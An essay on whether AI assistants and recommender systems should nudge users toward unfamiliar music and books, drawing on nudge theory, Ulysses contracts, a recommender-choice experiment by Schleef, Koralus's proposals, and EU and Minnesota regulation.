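Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend a mild form of paternalism in *Nudge* (2008). A nudge changes how people encounter their options without removing any, for example by enrolling employees in a pension plan they are free to leave. Thaler and Sunstein think nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves".

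For Hanna, the result of the test depends on when she judges. If the assistant puts jazz at the top of her list, she may approve on Sunday, resent it on Thursday and approve again a year later because her taste has changed. Sunstein has since accepted that the test gives no single answer when a nudge shapes the preferences by which people later judge it.

Robert Sugden, an economist who denies that people have a rational self inside them, objects that the test is less deferential than it seems, because nudgers often have little evidence that people themselves regard their choices as mistakes.

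This is a strong objection to nudging Hanna's father, who has never complained about his westerns. It is weaker in Hanna's case, because she has said she is in a rut. But she was talking about her listening in general, and that doesn't mean she regards any particular folk evening as a mistake.

### Asking to be held to it

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any order to release him. Philosophers and doctors call similar arrangements Ulysses contracts. For example, some people with bipolar disorder leave instructions asking for treatment during a future episode even if they refuse it at the time.

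The crew can ignore Ulysses' later orders because he predicted them and asked the crew to disregard them. He also had good reason to expect the Sirens' song to overpower his judgement, he would have died if the crew had obeyed, and the arrangement ended once the ship had passed them.

Suppose Hanna tells her AI assistant on Sunday, "Don't play me folk on Thursday, whatever I tell you." On Thursday she asks for folk, as she predicted she would. She is only tired, and if the assistant plays folk, she misses at most an evening of jazz. She may also know something she didn't know on Sunday, such as that she has a headache or that last week's record was dreadful. The assistant can't easily tell whether she has lapsed or changed her mind.

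A calculation with invented numbers shows the value of giving her an easy way out. A strict refusal to play folk benefits her by 3 points if she has lapsed, but harms her by 5 if she has really changed her mind. The refusal helps on average only if the chance of a lapse is above 5/8, or about 63%.

Now suppose the assistant reminds her of Sunday's request once, and plays folk if she asks again. The reminder works in half of her lapses, so its expected benefit in a lapse is 1.5 points. If she has changed her mind, she loses 0.5 points by having to ask twice. The reminder therefore helps whenever the chance of a lapse is above 0.5/(1.5 + 0.5), or 25%. The strict rule does better than the reminder only when that chance is above 75%.

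That fits the cases where strict commitments seem right. Gamblers who ban themselves from betting sites need a ban they can't lift at midnight, because an urge to bet at that hour is very likely a lapse and giving in could cost them their savings. With music and books, letting Hanna opt out easily does little harm and protects her if the assistant has misjudged her.

How easily Hanna can end the arrangement also affects whether she is still consenting. If she could end it with one sentence and doesn't, she probably still accepts it, but if she would have to search through a settings page, she may just not have got round to it. Koralus makes a similar point about pension plans, which some employees stay in because they never look at the form. Hanna therefore needs to know that she can end the arrangement, and the occasional question about whether she wants to continue reminds her.

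An earlier request can therefore justify one reminder, or a short delay that Hanna asked for herself. She might ask that cancelling the whole arrangement take effect only the next morning. But her earlier request can't justify refusing to play what she asks for now when she is making an ordinary choice of music.

### Somebody has to pick

Even with Hanna's full consent, somebody has to decide what to show her. Her request rules out folk music and crime novels, which leaves almost all of the world's music and books. She also can't easily judge the choices. She would notice a poor crime novel, but she can't tell whether the Malian guitarist is among the best in his country or just the most heavily promoted.

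Commercial interests could easily influence such choices. *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026) cites a theoretical model in which streaming services pay each time someone plays a song or film, so the most profitable policy is to steer subscribers towards items that cost the service less. A slot for unfamiliar music would suit this policy, because the listener has nothing to compare the music with.

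Other companies may try to influence the choice. Koralus warns that when many people's assistants apply the same central criteria, others have an incentive to exploit those criteria, and notes that agencies already sell help with appearing in ChatGPT's answers. If assistants favoured albums with few listeners and excellent reviews, some labels would soon learn to produce such albums.

A developer's taste can shape what an assistant suggests without anyone intending it. Free jazz and Portuguese poetry are a cultivated person's idea of broadening one's horizons. A romance about ice hockey players would be just as unfamiliar to Hanna, but an assistant trained on critics' lists might never suggest it. With political writing, the developer also has to decide which positions to include, and whether to represent them by their best authors or by ones who are easy to dismiss.

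Even if the assistant picks at random, somebody has to choose how it draws. In a catalogue of 1,000 albums, 900 might come from Britain and the United States and 100 from 50 other countries. If the assistant draws an album directly, the chance that it comes from one of those 50 countries is 10%. If it draws a country first and then an album, the chance is 50/52, or 96%. A label could also improve its chances by flooding the catalogue with albums. And most random picks would probably be mediocre, which matters if Hanna only has time for one record a week.

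Hanna could instead choose the sources, such as a radio station in Bamako, a local bookshop or her sister. She has then also consented to who picks for her, and that person may be able to explain the choice. But she can only name sources she already knows. Her assistant could suggest others, though that would give it some influence again.

Third, the assistant could disclose its criteria. It might tell her that it picks records from countries whose music she hasn't heard, that at least two critics there must have praised them, and that nobody can pay to have a record included. She can then object to a criterion, but she can't verify that the assistant follows it. Koralus adds that personalisation makes it harder for a community to notice a problem, because people who are shown different things have no shared experience to discuss. An outside auditor could compare what many users receive.

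The methods work better together. Hanna could name a few sources, and her assistant could draw one record a week from them at random and tell her where it came from. The developer would then have little opportunity to favour anybody, and Hanna would still get records that someone thought worth hearing.

### Can users simply choose a better algorithm?

People who dislike an assistant's choices can switch to a different recommender, but this protects them only if they can tell a good recommender from a bad one.

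Schleef tested this with 284 Americans, using lotteries that paid $0, $5 or $10. He first measured each person's attitude to risk, then had them choose from a list of ten lotteries in each round. One algorithm ranked the lotteries purely by their value to that person. The other also favoured lotteries that were cheap for an imaginary platform to provide. Everyone did ten rounds with each algorithm, labelled "Algorithm 1" and "Algorithm 2", and nobody learned what either was for.

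People chose lotteries worth $0.70 less on average with the platform's algorithm than with the one that served their interests. They did respond to the difference between the lists, taking the top lottery 44.6% of the time with the algorithm that served their interests and 21.3% with the platform's.

They then received $1, which they could spend to improve their chances of getting a particular algorithm for ten final rounds. The chances started at 50–50, and each percentage point cost two cents. On average, people spent a net $0.14 in favour of the algorithm that served them.

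Participants paid slightly too much for the better list, rather than too little. Only one round counted towards the payment, so an extra percentage point was worth about 1% of $0.70, or 0.7 cents. Everyone would have earned the most money by paying nothing. Some may have found the better list less tiring to use, but participants took about 18 seconds per choice with either list.

More worryingly, people's payments barely depended on how much the better algorithm had helped them. Their gains, their time savings and the order of the algorithms together explained only about 3% of the variation in what they paid. Schleef concludes that offering a choice of algorithms may not be enough to protect consumers.

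Twenty rounds with two unlabelled algorithms is a hard test, and people might do better if they knew what each was for. But the task was otherwise easier than Hanna's, because anyone can calculate a lottery's value, while she may need to hear a record several times to know what it is worth to her. The freedom to switch is still valuable, but it can't replace honest criteria and outside checks.

### Helping people inquire

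Koralus would change what assistants do, as well as who controls them. He thinks people may need help to avoid being overwhelmed by the number of decisions they face, but that the wrong help may lead them to follow priorities that aren't their own. He thinks AI makes nudging much more dangerous, since an assistant could nudge people in every part of their lives.

Sunstein defends nudges mainly by arguing that they are inevitable, because people always encounter their options in some arrangement. Koralus replies that people make many choices much the same way however the options are presented, and that an arrangement nobody designed differs from one built for a purpose. Old cities, for example, grew gradually, and calling them all planned would be misleading. This reply is less convincing for assistants, because a list of five records must have an order and somebody has designed the system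 that decides it.

His positive proposal rests on what he calls erotetic equilibrium. A judgement is in equilibrium if the person would keep it after considering the relevant questions. In his example, a customer in a hurry orders fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and would make the same choice after long reflection. If the delivery app shows a large sign about today's most popular dishes, the customer may order one of those for fear of missing out, which isn't a reason they would stand by.

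Koralus therefore wants assistants to behave like good philosophy tutors. A tutor makes sure students face the main questions but doesn't push them towards the tutor's own answers, and may be happy if they disagree. An assistant like this would ask Hanna what she hoped to find in free jazz and whether she would mind never hearing any, but it wouldn't rearrange her playlists to make her more likely to play it.

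The tutor still has influence, since Koralus accepts that the tutor's own views guide which questions come up. Answering questions also takes effort, and people who built their own feeds often wanted control without much work. Hanna can't find out whether she likes a record by discussing it. She has to listen to one, and somebody has to choose it.

Koralus also gives a reason to worry that curated surprises could replace exploration. He argues that people partly discover what they value by making decisions, and that they learn less from the world if a system has already ruled out some of the options. If something new arrives every Sunday, Hanna may stop going to the bookshop. None of the experiments on recommenders and assistants measured whether this happens. An assistant could reduce the risk by sometimes suggesting somewhere to look, such as a shop or a library shelf, instead of picking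 something for her.

Although Sunstein supports nudges, he also argues in *#Republic* (2017) that democracy needs people to come across things that nobody selected to suit them. He suggests that social media could offer a "serendipity button". His reason is largely civic, so showing people opposing views for that reason might not be paternalism by Dworkin's definition, but it could still be unwelcome. A button avoids this problem because people choose when to press it, but it misses everyone who never does, including some of the people Sunstein most wants to reach.

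A rival proposal would train recommenders to predict what people will endorse later, after reflection, rather than what they will click on now. This requires much less of users than a conversation with a tutor. It has some experimental support: people who read articles matched to their ideal preferences felt better off. But the system could misjudge what someone would endorse, or gain their endorsement by changing them.

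The two approaches can be combined if they are used for different decisions. Hanna should decide whether she wants unfamiliar music, how much of it, and from what sources. Within those limits, the assistant can sensibly choose between two Malian records by predicting which one she will later be glad of. Using such a prediction to decide that she ought to want unfamiliar music would be paternalistic.

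### What the law requires

European law gives people some control over recommender systems but doesn't require anyone to honour a wish like Hanna's. Article 27 of the Digital Services Act (in the text published by the Council of the European Union) requires online platforms to explain in plain language the main criteria behind their recommendations. Platforms that offer several ways of ranking must let users switch easily at any time. Article 25 bans manipulative design and lets the European Commission issue guidance on services that keep asking people to make a choice they have already made. An assistant that asked Hanna every day whether she was sure about the folk would be doing much the same.

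Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* shows that Article 38 goes further, requiring very large platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning automated use of personal data to assess someone. People have had to go to court for such options. Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) reports that the Dutch campaign group won twice against Meta in a case about letting users choose their own timeline, then spent months checking on Meta's apps whether the company had obeyed.

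But a version without profiling would not give Hanna what she wants, because a system can't avoid her usual music without information about what she listens to.

*EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, making it the first chatbot to come under these rules. The stricter duties apply from January 2027. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, the duties cover ChatGPT's search function, but it is unsettled whether they will cover ordinary chat. Vermeulen and Lemoine also note that OpenAI plans to let advertisers place ads in ChatGPT across Europe, which makes it more important to know how ChatGPT selects its suggestions. However, search engines don't have to disclose their ranking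 criteria in their terms and conditions, according to *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA*, a note by the law firm Freshfields.

Minnesota's law comes closer to distinguishing what Hanna says from what she plays. The Minnesota Legislature's *Definitions* describe "expressed preferences" as freely given, considered, specific and unambiguous, and forbid platforms to derive them from time spent, comments or reposts. Under the Legislature's *Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025), platforms must explain how they assess these preferences and how much weight they give them, but they don't have to follow them. The law doesn't apply to streaming services or search engines.

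*SF 4380* (2026), a bill introduced in the Minnesota Legislature, would require online platforms that use personal data to make recommendations to let users state what they want more or less of, and to take all reasonable steps to comply with those requests. By default, their recommender systems would also have to serve each user's "deliberate and forward-looking preferences or aspirations". To check the results, platforms would have to pay for independent audits and, whenever they changed a recommender, keep some users on the old design for at least a year.

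If Hanna told a music service covered by the bill that she wanted unfamiliar records, it could no longer ignore her request just because she kept playing folk. But the bill also lets platforms use survey-based predictions to identify people's aspirations. A service could therefore decide that her father aspires to free jazz because people like him said in a survey that they did, and he would have to tell it that he prefers westerns.
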